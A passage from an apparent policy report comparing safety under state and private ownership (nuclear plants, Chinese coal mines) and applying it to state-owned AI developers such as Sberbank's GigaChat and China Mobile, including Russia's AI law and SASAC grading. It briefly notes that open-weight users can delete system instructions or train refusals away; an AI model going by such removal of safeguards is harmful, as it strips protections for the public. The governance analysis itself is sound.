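Hausman adds two warnings that matter for AI. The risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly, so the study uses smaller incidents and assumes that they rise and fall with that risk. The explanation also depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because carelessness costs the owner money when it leads to a shutdown. An owner who expects to close a plant soon anyway has less reason to pay for repairs.

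According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, research by Bier found a link between financial pressure and poor safety records, especially among airlines and railways, though it is not clear which causes which. If financial pressure does make firms less safe, an owner who covers a firm's losses could improve its safety.

The profit motive probably does less to promote safety at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. A reactor stops earning money as soon as it shuts down, but a language model can keep earning money after giving someone dangerous advice, and its developer may never hear about the harm. A developer that gives its model away has no sales of it to lose.

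### Coal mines in China

Chinese coal mining offers a comparison that does involve state ownership, and the differences are enormous. ESMAP's *Toward a Sustainable Coal Sector in China* (2004), a report from a programme of the World Bank and the United Nations, gives official figures for 2001:

| Type of mine | Deaths | Deaths per million tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key state mines (the large ones) | 749 | 1.2 |
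| Other state mines | 1,007 | 4.6 |
| Township and village mines | 3,645 | 11.8 |

Township mines had about ten times as many deaths per tonne of coal as key state mines. The gap had widened because the death rate in key state mines fell from 4.5 in 1980 to 1.3 in 2002, while the rate in township mines stayed high. The true gap was probably wider, since township mines hid more of their deaths. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of embedded non-safety regulation games*, also describe township mines as much deadlier than state mines from 1980 to 2014.

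Much of the gap comes from size and machinery. *The Role of Coal Mine Regulation in Regional Development* (Xu and Nakajima, 2013) reports that most township mines had fewer than ten workers and poor equipment. Mechanised mines also look better when measured by deaths per tonne than by deaths per worker. At Tianchi in Shanxi province, a plan to merge small mines into a modern one was expected to produce eight times as much coal with 1.4 times as many employees. If each worker's risk stayed the same, deaths per tonne would still fall by more than 80%, enough to take a mine from 11.8 to about 2.

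The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate state from private owners, because township and village mines had close ties to local governments, and some mines in private hands were former state mines that the government had contracted out. The key state mines also received much more government assistance. In 2001, they and other state coal enterprises received 13.8 billion yuan, about a tenth of it for equipment and technology, while small mines received very little. A soft budget may therefore have saved lives in the state mines, though spending some of that money on the small mines might have saved more.

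A 1998 change in China allows a better test because the mines stayed in state ownership. That March, the central government handed management of key state mines to the provinces, and in February 2001 it took back safety supervision. Using data from 1995 to 2005, Jia and Nie (2011) found in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* that death rates in these mines rose sharply while the provinces were in charge.

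Jia and Nie suspected that officials were letting managers use dangerous methods in return for bribes, and reasoned that this would be easier for officials with local roots. In the provincial period, death rates were about twice as high where the vice-governor in charge of safety was a native of the province. Death rates were also lower in provinces that published more newspapers per person, although newspaper output is a crude measure of scrutiny where the state controls the press.

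Coal prices were also very low around 1999, which could have led mines everywhere to spend less on safety. Low prices can't easily explain why the provinces with native vice-governors did so much worse, but having a native vice-governor is only a rough sign of collusion. *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), the published version, describes decentralisation as correlated with higher death rates. Still, if the result is right, safety at state-owned firms can vary greatly depending on who supervises them.

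The central government could also make its own mines more dangerous. In August 2005 it began closing small mines and expected the large state mines to replace their output. China Labour Bulletin's *Bone and Blood* (2008) argues that this pushed state mines further beyond their safe capacity. One of its examples is the Dongfeng mine in Heilongjiang, run by a subsidiary of the Longmei Mining Group, where a coal dust explosion killed 171 people in November 2005. Before the explosion, the mine had exceeded its monthly production limit in every month that year except July. The state had both a safety goal and a production goal, and production was easier to measure. A ministry that closes risky private AI developers and asks a state-owned one to fill the gap could run into the same problem.

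China tried to make officials care about safety by threatening their jobs. ESMAP describes a rule that would dismiss a county magistrate if an accident killed three or more people. The threat of dismissal gives officials a personal reason to prevent accidents, which a fine on a state company may not. It also gives them a reason to hide accidents, and China Labour Bulletin cites considerable evidence that local authorities did so, especially when fewer than ten people died.

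The death rate in China's coal mines fell from about five per million tonnes in the 1990s to 0.3 in 2013, according to *The Conversation*, and has been below 0.1 since 2018, according to *Variance Analysis in China’s Coal Mine Accident Studies Based on Data Mining*. In *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, Wright (2021) considers it almost impossible that concealment explains the fall. Wright credits economic development and changes in the labour market, but thinks that state commitment and policy were central to how fast and how far the rate fell.

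The government acted on that commitment through regulation as well as ownership, closing tens of thousands of small mines. Nationalising mines did not guarantee safety. After Shanxi province renationalised its small private mines, China Labour Bulletin reported that a third of the safety equipment at key state mines was obsolete.

### The environmental record of listed companies

The most direct support for state ownership comes from *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, for which Hsu, Liang and Matos compiled data on state shareholdings in listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. They found that state-owned companies respond more to environmental issues than other companies do, and that the difference is similar for social issues. The companies in this sample are more like Sberbank or the listed arm of China Mobile than American water boards are.

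The effect was stronger in countries with weak environmental regulation, which fits the idea that a government can use its shares to get what it has failed to get through law. It was also stronger in companies with more operations at home, as one would expect if states care most about harm to their own citizens.

An earlier version of *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* found that state ownership had a stronger effect on environmental engagement when the government held shares directly than when a sovereign wealth fund held them. This is a reason for caution about Humain, because a sovereign wealth fund owns it. The same version also found that environmental engagement did not lower a company's market value.

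Hsu and colleagues did not find a similar effect on the quality of governance. This makes their findings weaker evidence for AI, where much of safety depends on governance. For example, someone has to be able to stop a launch, and the board has to hear about bad test results. Environmental engagement also may not reduce pollution, since a company can adopt policies and publish targets without cutting its emissions. Finally, governments choose which companies to own, so state-owned companies may differ from others in ways that no dataset records.

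*Government's green grip* reports that companies in China under intermediate levels of government had better environmental performance than those under the most central or most local control. It suggests that pressure from several authorities at once improves performance, while the freedom of local governments worsens it. China Mobile and China Telecom answer to a central body, so on this evidence they are not in the most favourable position. However, the coal mines seem to have been safer under central supervision, and nobody has shown which pattern AI developers would follow.

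### What could carry over to AI

The findings on enforcement are the most likely to carry over to AI, because they depend on how regulators and public bodies deal with each other and not on the technology. An official who hesitates to fine a city's power plant has at least as much reason to hesitate to fine a national AI champion. The Chinese coal evidence probably applies too, since collusion needs only a supervisor and a manager with something to offer each other. A private developer with friends in government could also benefit from such collusion.

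Overall accident records will be much less useful. Coal mines killed thousands of people a year, so researchers could compare death rates by owner. Severe AI accidents may be so rare that even a large difference in risk would not show up in the records. In an invented example, five private developers each have a 1% chance of a severe accident every year, and five state-owned developers each have a 2% chance. After ten years, there is a 22% chance that neither group has had an accident, and only about a 47% chance that the state-owned group has had more accidents than the private one, even though its developers are twice as dangerous. This example has 100 yearly records of developers, whereas Konisky and Teodoro had more than 49,000 yearly records of power plants and hospitals.

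Researchers can try to avoid this problem by counting smaller incidents, as Hausman did. Engineers understand fairly well how a reactor malfunction can lead to a disaster, but people disagree about which small AI failures are warnings of large ones. A model that refuses more questions about pathogens may look safer on a test, but users can train the refusals away if its weights are open.

Even an agreed safety limit doesn't help if managers ignore it. Jia and Nie describe a gas explosion that killed 32 miners in Henan province in October 2010. Gas levels had passed the limit 22 hours earlier, but the managers disregarded the warning. The mine had a meter and a limit set by someone else, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own tests and set their own thresholds, which gives managers at public and private firms more room to explain away a bad result.

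A mine accident also happens in a known place with a known owner. But if criminals use an open-weight model on their own computers, investigators may never learn which model they used. The developer could then have a clean record because nobody traced the harm to it.

The monitoring violations of water utilities suggest a more practical comparison, because a utility's failure to take samples or report them on time can be detected before any disaster. Outsiders can likewise check whether an AI developer published a safety framework, ran the tests it promised and released the results before launch. These checks measure diligence rather than danger, so a developer could pass them all and still miss a serious risk. But they work for both state-owned and private developers, and can reveal differences between them long before an accident does.

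## Sberbank in Russia

Sberbank publishes a lot about what GigaChat can do but much less about how it would handle a dangerous model. After its 2024 shareholder meeting, it did not announce who was on its board. Sanctions explain some of this secrecy.

### The owner and the board

The Russian government owns 50% of Sberbank plus one share and holds 52.32% of the votes, according to Interfax's *Russian Dep PM Novak could replace Chernyshenko on Sberbank supervisory board* (2025). Its share of the votes is higher because preference shares normally carry no vote. Until the government bought its stake in 2020, Sberbank's main owner was the central bank, which is also its banking regulator.

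Zonebourse's investor database profile, *Anton Siluanov*, lists the finance minister as Sberbank's chairman from September 2020. The government nominated him to the board again in February 2025, though this doesn't confirm that he still chairs it. A finance minister has a direct interest in the bank's profits. In mid-2026 Sberbank approved a record dividend of 850.2 billion roubles ($10.9bn), according to IntelliNews' *CEO of Russia’s Sberbank Gref call for ending “military action*, and about half of that goes to the state.

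Interfax also named the fourteen candidates for the board in 2024:

| Background | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government and presidential administration | 4 | Siluanov; Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister |
| Sberbank's management | 2 | Herman Gref, the chief executive; Alexander Vedyakhin, his first deputy |
| Universities and research institutes | 6 | The president of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology |
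| Finance | 2 | The chairman of the Moscow Exchange |

Sberbank didn't disclose whom the shareholders elected, so outsiders can't count the independent directors, which they could do before the sanctions. Sberbank's *Item 4. Election of the Members of the Supervisory Board*, from 2020, marks each independent candidate. Three of them, Nikolay Kudryavtsev, Aleksander Kuleshov and Gennady Melikyan, were candidates again in 2024. The foreigners were gone by then, including Esko Aho, a former Finnish prime minister whom Sberbank's *Вопрос 4. Об избрании членов Наблюдательного совета* also marked as independent.

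Even then, the bank applied the term "independent" loosely. In a 2019 filing in the database FinancialReports, the board recognised Kudryavtsev as independent although he met a formal criterion of affiliation with the state. At the time, Kudryavtsev was rector of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and Kuleshov was president of Skoltech. Scientists from AI centres at both institutions work with the bank, according to the AI Alliance's *Sberbank Summarized the Company’s Research Activities in 2025* (2026). A university head whose institution works with the bank may understand AI better than most bank directors but also be reluctant to challenge the bank's managers.

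Directors' independence matters here because, under rules from Sberbank (2020), only independent directors may join the board's audit, pay and risk committees. If those rules still apply, a few directors whom the bank won't name would be the ones to ask whether a model is too dangerous to release.

At Sberbank's 2026 shareholder meeting, Gref said that everyone in the country wanted a swift end to "the military action". Senior Russian executives rarely comment publicly on the war. Though mild, the remark suggests that Gref has some room to disagree with the state, despite its control of the bank.

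### Secrecy and sanctions

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies imposed sanctions on Sberbank. Russian authorities then let banks publish less, because published details can help foreign governments find new targets for sanctions. Interfax (2025) reported in December that Sberbank was keeping its board's agenda secret under a temporary right to withhold such information. The bank listed the election of its board on the programme for its June 2026 annual general meeting, but the event's page, Sber's *AGM x Shareholders Club*, does not name the candidates.

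The published accounts are also incomplete. In the *Summary Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, Sberbank's auditor warns that the summary lacks some disclosures required by international accounting standards and that reading it is no substitute for reading the full accounts.

Under a Bank of Russia letter on disclosure in 2026, banks send their complete accounts to the central bank but leave out of the published version anything that could lead to sanctions. Before giving information to anyone else, they should weigh the risk of sanctions against themselves, their business partners and people connected with them, and they should protect what they share, for example with a confidentiality agreement. The letter is about banking rather than AI, but its advice on outsiders is broad, and Sberbank would presumably apply it if a foreign laboratory asked for GigaChat's safety tests.

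An American evaluator such as METR would generally need a US government licence to work for Sberbank. Evaluators elsewhere might also hesitate, because OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, attaches a warning of "secondary sanctions" to its entry for Sberbank's pension fund. The US can impose these sanctions on foreigners who deal with a listed organisation.

Some journalists who cover the bank also risk prosecution. The Moscow Times (2026), which covers the bank's results, reports that Russian prosecutors have designated the newspaper an "undesirable" organisation, which makes its work a crime.

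Sberbank's open-weight releases partly make up for this. Anyone can download GigaChat and test it without the bank's permission, which nobody can do with Claude or China Mobile's JT-4.1 Flash. But outsiders can test only models that Sberbank has already released, when it is too late to stop the release. They can't see what the bank's own testers found, or whether anyone listened to them. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose which test results to publish, though the public at least knows who their directors are.

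### GigaChat

Many Russian companies adapt Chinese open-weight models, but Sberbank trains GigaChat from scratch, at much greater expense. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI development at the bank, told TNGlobal that a company without control over the first and most expensive stage of training has no control over the final product. He added that foreign developers might stop releasing their models.

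In November 2025 Sberbank released the weights of two models, GigaChat Ultra Preview and GigaChat Lightning, under the MIT licence, which puts almost no limits on what users do. Lightning is small enough to run on a laptop. In *Europe's largest open-source AI release*, a sponsored article in Business Report, the bank's head of technology, Andrey Belevtsev, says the release was meant to let any Russian company install the models inside its own closed systems and train them further on confidential data, which he calls "true technological sovereignty".

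This arrangement suits a hospital that wants to keep its patients' records private. It also prevents Sberbank from seeing how people use the model, so unlike a company that runs its model on its own servers, Sberbank can't notice misuse or cut off a dangerous user.

GigaChat 3.1 Ultra followed in March 2026. It has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion of them at a time, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), a results page on a Russian benchmark. The page also includes the instructions that Sberbank places before every conversation. They tell GigaChat to answer safely, in accordance with current Russian law, and to rank Sberbank's instructions above the user's. But someone who runs the model on their own computer can delete these instructions, leaving only the safety behavior that the bank trained into the weights.

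The same page lists 32 Nvidia H100 chips as the hardware for the test. American export controls bar the sale of these chips to Russia, so sanctions have made computing power scarce there but not unavailable.

### The political mandate

In November 2025, Vedyakhin compared national language models to nuclear weapons. He told Reuters that "a new 'nuclear club' is emerging globally" and that a country either has its own model or stays outside. Bryanski's *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners* also reports that Vedyakhin thinks Russia needs at least two or three original models, not "retrained foreign models", for public services, healthcare and education. The week before, Putin had called home-grown models vital to Russian sovereignty.

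The comparison with nuclear states is about power and membership, and it doesn't extend to control. Nuclear states restrict access to their warheads, while Sberbank puts GigaChat's weights on the internet for anyone to copy. The bank presumably doesn't think today's models are dangerous in the way warheads are, and it may be right, but it hasn't published tests that would show this.

Vedyakhin warned that returns on AI investment were "either very distant or not visible at all", and expected Russia to fall further behind in computing power. On this view, Russia needs its own model to avoid depending on foreign ones, but it doesn't need the best model in the world. That should weaken the pressure to race, since a model released six months late would still serve this purpose.

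If Sberbank rushes to release a model, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. The bank made a profit of 1,706 billion roubles in 2025, or about 4.7 billion a day, so the 4–6 billion roubles that experts estimate for developing its new model is roughly one day's profit. It already carries losses outside its main business, where it spent 719 billion roubles in 2025 and earned 563 billion.

Launch deadlines could be a stronger source of pressure. Sberbank presented its 2025 models at AI Journey, an annual November conference where Putin often speaks, and released GigaChat 4 late the following November. An executive who has promised the president a new model by a set date has a personal reason not to delay it. This is an inference from the dates and doesn't show that Sberbank skipped any tests.

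Sberbank offers national models to friendly governments, and the Russian state would bear little of the damage if one of them failed abroad. The buyer would therefore need to run its own tests, but a government that buys its AI from another country may not have people who can do so.

### What Sberbank means by safety

Sberbank's board has adopted five principles for AI, which EWDN's *Sber adopts artificial intelligence ethics principles* reproduces. The principles are that AI should be secure, explainable, reliable, responsible and fair. The first comes closest to addressing severe risk, as it commits the bank to keeping its AI "governable and controllable as much as possible" and to not letting risks "spiral out of control or cause harm to humans".

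The principles bind every company in the group. A working group within the company's environmental, social and governance committee puts them into practice. When someone in the bank asks, it examines the risks of using AI in the bank's operations and assesses the consequences with the group's risk committee. This lets staff raise concerns, but no review happens unless someone asks for one, and the process covers the bank's use of AI more clearly than the release of a model to the public. Gref said at the time that the principles would become more specific.

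In April 2025 Sberbank published a catalogue of 70 threats to AI systems, covering every stage from preparing data to using the finished model. It deals with the privacy and integrity of data, according to www1.ru's *Russia's First Cyber Threat Model for AI Systems Presented by Sberbank*. A bank has good reasons to worry about these things, and protecting its systems well also makes them harder to steal or sabotage. But a model could help someone make a pathogen without any leak or break-in, while working exactly as its user intended.

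Vedyakhin calls the bank's approach to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) "controlled autonomy". In the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026), he argues that mistakes in healthcare and complex production are too serious to leave the work to machines. He says agents would be ready for critical infrastructure "only when we have accumulated reliability statistics on routine tasks". This rule is sensible and is the closest Sberbank has come to announcing a threshold, but Vedyakhin doesn't specify how reliable an agent must be or who decides.

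According to the same article, Sberbank issued a loan to a corporate client in late 2025 with no employee involved from application to decision. At an exhibition in July 2026, the bank showed GigaNetwork, where agents from different companies negotiate with each other, and GigaAgent, a "self-developing" agent that visitors could watch evolve.

A profit-making bank handles the risk of bad automated loans well, whoever owns it. Sberbank has long experience of credit losses, and set aside 647 billion roubles for them in 2025. If automated lending goes wrong, the losses will show up in its accounts within a few years, and managers will have to explain them.

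GigaAgent is harder to judge because the announcement doesn't specify which parts of itself the agent can change or who can stop it. "Self-developing" could mean that the agent saves notes about what worked, which is common, or that it rewrites its own code, which would call for much stricter control.

None of the documents described here sets a capability threshold for GigaChat, reports a test of whether it could help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, or commits the bank to halting development if a model proves too dangerous. The bank has not signed the Seoul commitments, which would have required it to publish a framework. Sberbank may still have such rules or tests internally, and its secrecy makes this more plausible than it would be at a more open company. Most private developers haven't published a safety framework either. METR counted twelve that had at the end of 2025.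 The gap matters more at Sberbank than at a small start-up because the bank gives away its largest models.

### The AI Alliance

Sberbank also plays a large part in setting standards for the rest of the industry. Vedyakhin chairs the supervisory board of the AI Alliance, an association of large Russian technology, industrial and financial companies, according to the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026). The Alliance develops standards and ethics codes for using AI in critical sectors, including a code for medicine that it wrote with doctors.

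A commission oversees the industry's general code of ethics. Its chairman, Andrey Neznamov, and its executive secretary, Sofia Fokina, both work at Sberbank's Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Center. The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council* also lists both among the thirty members of a council that advises on moral questions. The council includes lawyers, academics, company managers, three Orthodox priests, a rabbi and a mufti. One member leads work on methods for assessing the risks of AI systems, but no member's listed job involves testing models for dangerous abilities.

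If the largest developer runs the body that oversees the rules, that body is unlikely to adopt a rule that would embarrass the developer. American companies have similar influence over their own voluntary standards. In Russia, however, the state that might correct a weak industry code also owns a majority of the company leading work on the code.

The Alliance's benchmark, MERA, provides a partial test of whether Sberbank abuses its position. The bank said that Ultra Preview ranked first on MERA in November 2025, but GigaChat 3.1 Ultra ranks only 22nd. If Sberbank had rigged the benchmark, its flagship would probably rank higher.

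MERA does include some questions about harm and ethics:

| What the test measures | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the less harmful of two answers | 93% |
| Choosing the more honest of two answers | 82% |
| Recognising hate speech | 88% |
| Ethical judgements | 65th place |
| Multiple-choice virology questions | 55% on one set, 95% on another |

These tests measure whether the model can identify the better answer, but a model that can do so may still give the worse one when a user insists. The virology scores are also a poor measure of danger, because they vary widely between sets and passing a virology exam doesn't require being able to grow a virus. To find out whether GigaChat could help make a weapon, an evaluator would have to try to get that help from it, preferably after training it not to refuse.

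### Russia's AI law

In July 2026 Putin signed Russia's first general law on large AI models. According to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*, under an earlier, stricter draft, operators would have had to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law, and federal security bodies would have checked a category of "trusted" models. The drafters removed much of this before the Duma passed the law. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that they also dropped mandatory labels for AI content and left responsibility for harm to later rules.

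| | Earlier versions | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Operators test for illegal uses | No specific test for dangerous abilities |
| State security checks | Required for "trusted" models | Category removed |
| Liability for harm | Special provisions | Left to later rules |
| Labels on AI content | Mandatory | Users must be able to add them |

The law applies to general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives GigaChat as an example of such a model. The law sets no higher tier for more powerful models, so a model with one billion parameters falls under the same rules as GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, which has 702 billion.

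The main innovation is a pair of official labels, "sovereign" and "national". A Russian developer must carry out every stage of a sovereign model's development, while a national model may include open-source foreign components. For either label, the developer must be under Russian control, keep data in Russian-owned data centres and pass a check that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional" spiritual and moral values. A company counts as Russian-controlled if the Russian state or Russian citizens with no other nationality control more than half its votes, so Sberbank meets that requirement.

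Developers with a label can receive state support and train on publicly accessible copyrighted works without infringing copyright. They may also gain captive customers, because from March 2027 the government can require certain users to choose only sovereign or national models. In October, prime minister Mikhail Mishustin confirmed that the requirement would cover critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas but promised to preserve competition, according to the parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta. Systems already in operation have until September 2032 to comply if they keep their data in Russia.

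In return, these developers take on three duties, which Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes. They must:

- take organisational and technical measures to keep the model secure;
- write operating rules, including limits on its use and procedures for updating and retiring it;
- keep technical documents that are detailed enough for someone to assess the model's security.

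The law doesn't specify the security measures, but the government may do so later. The government could use these duties to require tests for dangerous abilities, since a developer can't honestly describe a model's limitations without testing it. For now, the duties leave most decisions to Sberbank.

The values check is more concrete. Ведомости reported in August that officials and companies had agreed to have independent laboratories carry it out, instead of a single appointed body. The check is voluntary, but a developer needs it for state support and access to government procurement. A manager at Sberbank therefore has a much stronger incentive to make GigaChat answer questions about family and history as the government would like than to find out whether it can write a computer worm. The part of the check that covers compliance with Russian law might catch some dangerous instructions,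 depending on what the laboratories ask. Once the laboratories exist, the government could also give them a second list of tests, which would be easier than building a new testing system.

Officials expect sovereign and national models to be deployed first in important critical infrastructure, according to the government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, but Vedyakhin wants agents to be shown to be reliable on routine tasks before they are used there. The two aims are compatible if a power company starts by using GigaChat to summarise documents, but less so if it lets the model operate equipment.

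Sberbank has a formal role in AI governance because it is both a developer and a state company. According to the law firm Firm.One, the law lets developers of sovereign and national models help write ethical rules and propose changes to state policy. The prime minister signs the list of government nominees for Sberbank's board and also leads the government that will decide who must use such models. These ties don't prove that Sberbank wrote the law to suit itself, but an official who wanted to add a strict test would have to burden a company whose chairman may be the finance minister.

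Stricter rules could still come. According to Firm.One, work continues on other federal laws about the safe use of AI, including the earlier, tougher draft. The law also lets developers insure against liability for harm. If insurers charged more for riskier models, managers would have a reason to test them, but Sberbank sells insurance itself and might keep the risk within the group.

### Yandex

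Yandex, which leads Russia's AI effort alongside Sberbank, is privately owned. A group of Russian investors and managers bought its Russian business from its Dutch parent in 2024. A fine on Yandex would therefore cost its owners the full amount, unlike a fine on Sberbank.

The two companies are otherwise in similar positions. Yandex belongs to the AI Alliance, and its director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, sits on the same ethics council as Sberbank's staff. If Russian citizens control Yandex, it can qualify for the same labels and support, and it would then face the same values check. A private company that wants government customers therefore also has reasons to please the Kremlin, much as Shleifer and Vishny's theory predicts.

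Sberbank has released open models many times larger than those of Yandex and T-Bank, two private members of the Alliance. The Alliance lists Yandex's open models as the YandexGPT 5 Lite series, and T-Bank's as having 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The difference could have a commercial motive, because Yandex may want customers to pay for its best model while Sberbank earns most of its money from banking. The state's wish for a national technology that everyone can use is another possible reason for Sberbank's releases.

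## China Mobile, China Telecom and state-funded developers in China

The Chinese state owns the parent groups of China Mobile and China Telecom, whereas the Russian government holds only a bare majority of Sberbank's shares. The Chinese Communist Party has the final say over who runs the parent groups, and officials grade their leaders every year. Beijing could use this power to make the two companies careful with AI, but the instructions it has published are mostly to build more AI and use it faster.

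### Who runs the companies

SASAC holds the central government's shares in 100 non-financial companies, known as central enterprises. Each usually has a parent group, which SASAC typically owns outright, and hundreds of subsidiaries, some of them listed on a stock exchange. *Red and Green* (Leutert and Zhu, 2026), a study of the people who run China's state power companies, explains that the group's chairman often chairs the main subsidiaries too. The parent therefore stays in control even where private investors own part of a subsidiary.

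The Communist Party's Central Organization Department and more senior Party bodies, rather than SASAC, choose the heads of the most important central enterprises, which include China Mobile. These executives hold a rank equivalent to vice-minister and can move into government, but most don't. Of the power company leaders who left their posts between 2003 and 2022, 31 went to another state enterprise, nine to the central government and four to local governments, while 41 retired or lost their jobs.

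The board is weaker than in most private companies. It approves budgets and large investments, but it has no authority to select or assess senior managers or set their pay. A director who thought a model too dangerous to release could object, but couldn't threaten to replace the people who wanted to release it.

The company's Party committee also considers major decisions before the board does. Under draft SASAC rules on company planning, the committee must study any major planning matter, such as a new development plan, before the board decides on it. SASAC reviews the plan and monitors how the company carries it out. The same person can be both Party secretary and chairman, in which case the chairman has already considered the proposal as Party secretary before it reaches the board.

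This arrangement gives a cautious person one more chance to stop something. But the committee's members belong to the organisation that set the company's AI goals, so they are unlikely to be the most sceptical people in the company. The planning rules also deal with strategy, and it isn't clear that the committee would ever consider the release of a single model.

Official texts call for both business independence and Party control. Article 3 of a 2026 draft revision of China's law on state-owned assets requires both Party leadership over the management of those assets and the separation of government from enterprise. The covering notice to the CCP Central Committee's *Regulations on the Work of Grassroots Organizations of State-owned Enterprises* (2019) directs Party committees to treat their work in state enterprises as a way of consolidating the Party's rule. Managers receive both messages,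 but they know that the Party decides promotions.

### How SASAC grades managers

SASAC grades central enterprises and their leaders from A to E each year, based on financial results. In strategic sectors, it also considers whether they supported national strategy, contributed to national security and completed important state projects.

Profit still matters a great deal. According to a 2019 magazine article on the appraisal rules, SASAC offered extra points to companies that met its top target of raising net profit by more than 7% or matching their best year ever. In the same period, the government made telephone companies charge less for mobile data. This and cuts to electricity prices cost central enterprises more than 200 billion yuan, but SASAC still expected their combined net profit to grow by 9%. Managers therefore had to carry out the price cuts and make up the lost income elsewhere.

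China Policy's *how is the SOE scorecard shifting* reports that SASAC widened the appraisal to five measures in January 2024, including the share of revenue from strategic emerging industries and a "functional value" that covers a company's service to the state. SASAC's chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, said that priority should go to a company's contribution to its strategic mission, not just its financial returns. By 2025, 76% of the indicators in the annual appraisal were specific to individual companies. SASAC is now drafting rules that define each enterprise's purpose.

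China Policy warns that weak performers could present poor commercial results as strategic necessity. A national AI model would be a convenient excuse because technological independence is hard to price. This is a milder form of soft budget constraint, since the company may not need a rescue if its owner agrees that the losses were worthwhile.

Executives' pay for good performance grades is capped. Macao News reports that their basic salary is about twice the average employee's wage and that performance pay can't exceed twice the basic salary. They can therefore earn at most about six times the average wage, before any long-term bonus. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, modest rewards like these suit jobs in which some of the important work is hard to measure. Promotion is probably the stronger incentive, and it depends on how the Party judges the executive.

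Career timing also matters. Heads of central enterprises are supposed to retire at 60, and Leutert and Zhu describe a "59 phenomenon", in which some officials make risky investments in the hope of one last promotion. Others become so cautious that they do almost nothing. Transfers between state enterprises have also become more common. Leaders of state power companies made 26 such moves between 2012 and 2022, up from five in the previous decade. If telecom companies are similar, an executive who releases a model too early could have moved to another company before anyone notices the harm.

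### Whether any target concerns AI safety

None of the appraisal targets described above concerns AI safety. China Mobile could have a safety target that outsiders don't know about, since most of its indicators are specific to the company. But SASAC talks openly about profit, carbon and AI adoption, and it would probably have mentioned a safety target too if it considered one important.

SASAC's regulation of carbon and pollution shows what it can do when it takes a risk seriously. In 2007 it ordered central enterprises to cut their energy use per unit of output by 20%, and their main pollutants by 10%, by 2010. According to a SASAC presentation, every central enterprise must now have a carbon committee and a plan with a timetable, and its board chairman is the first person SASAC holds accountable. Hove (2026) estimates that low-carbon development and the green transition each make up around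 20% of the available appraisal points. Under a harsher rule in a 2014 notice, one major breach of energy or environmental rules can prevent a company and its leaders from getting a good grade, however well they did otherwise.

SASAC could treat AI in much the same way, making the chairman answerable for model safety and withholding good grades from any company that releases a model without testing it for dangerous abilities. As with water sampling, it would be easy to check whether a company ran a test. In China's coal mines, severe personal penalties also gave officials a reason to hide accidents, so penalizing a company for skipping a test would be safer than penalizing it for reporting a bad result.

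SASAC already has some of the powers it would need to enforce a safety framework. Under its compliance rules for central enterprises, it appraises how well each company's compliance system works and can punish violations of laws, industry standards or the company's own internal rules. If China Mobile adopted a safety framework as an internal rule, ignoring it would be a compliance failure that SASAC, as the company's owner, could act on. Few private developers have a shareholder with a similar written power.

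SASAC's other accountability efforts focus more narrowly on protecting state assets. China Services Info's *New moves to tighten oversight at SOEs* describes measures that direct investigators to look beneath surface violations for possible embezzlement of those assets. A model that helped criminals attack a foreign hospital would not obviously reduce the value of any state asset.

### The "AI+" campaign

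"AI+" is a government campaign to spread AI through the economy, and SASAC runs the part for central enterprises. *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026) reports that Zhang told these enterprises at a meeting on 10 February 2026 to "raise their political stance", which in Party language means treating a task as a political duty and not merely a business opportunity. SASAC also asked for a greater sense of urgency, breakthroughs in large language models and faster conversion of research into industrial products. The article mentions reliability as a desirable quality in AI applications, but no safety target.

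A government guideline for the wider campaign calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An article from the World Internet Conference quotes a researcher who thinks central enterprises are the group most likely to approach the first goal. Enterprises could put meeting such easily measured goals ahead of careful testing.

Central enterprises invested 7.4 trillion yuan (about $1 trillion) in strategic emerging industries over three years, or 42% of their total investment, according to figures Zhang gave in March (Ren 2026, *Central SOEs make strides in AI and quantum tech*). The category also includes electric cars, new materials and aerospace, and Zhang gave no separate figure for AI. The enterprises' AI computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years, roughly quadrupling each year. Zhang didn't mention the starting point, and growth that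 fast is easier from a small base.

SASAC's vice-chairman, Pang Xiaogang, said in January that the agency would write a dedicated AI strategy for central enterprises for 2026–30 (Zhong, 2026, *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push*). The companies had already developed more than 1,000 uses for AI, including fault prediction on the southern power grid. A Chinese newspaper's account of the same briefing mentions safety as a condition for sharing data from sectors such as transport and energy. The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security, and here it probably refers to protecting the data. If SASAC wanted to require model testing, the new strategy would be an obvious place to do it.

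SASAC does have a reason to want one, because it owns many of the customers as well as the developers. If a faulty model from China Mobile damaged the power grid, one SASAC company would have harmed another, and SASAC would bear much of the loss.

### What the two companies build

China Mobile developed its first large Jiutian model in 2023 and launched a separate company, China Mobile Jiutian Artificial Intelligence Technology, in July 2025, according to China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025). The "JT" in JT-4.1 Flash stands for Jiutian. The Star reports that the group has also made more than 50 models for particular industries, and that a smaller general model, Jiutian 35B, ranks second among lightweight models on international lists. This ranking is of limited use for comparing Jiutian 35B with the largest models.

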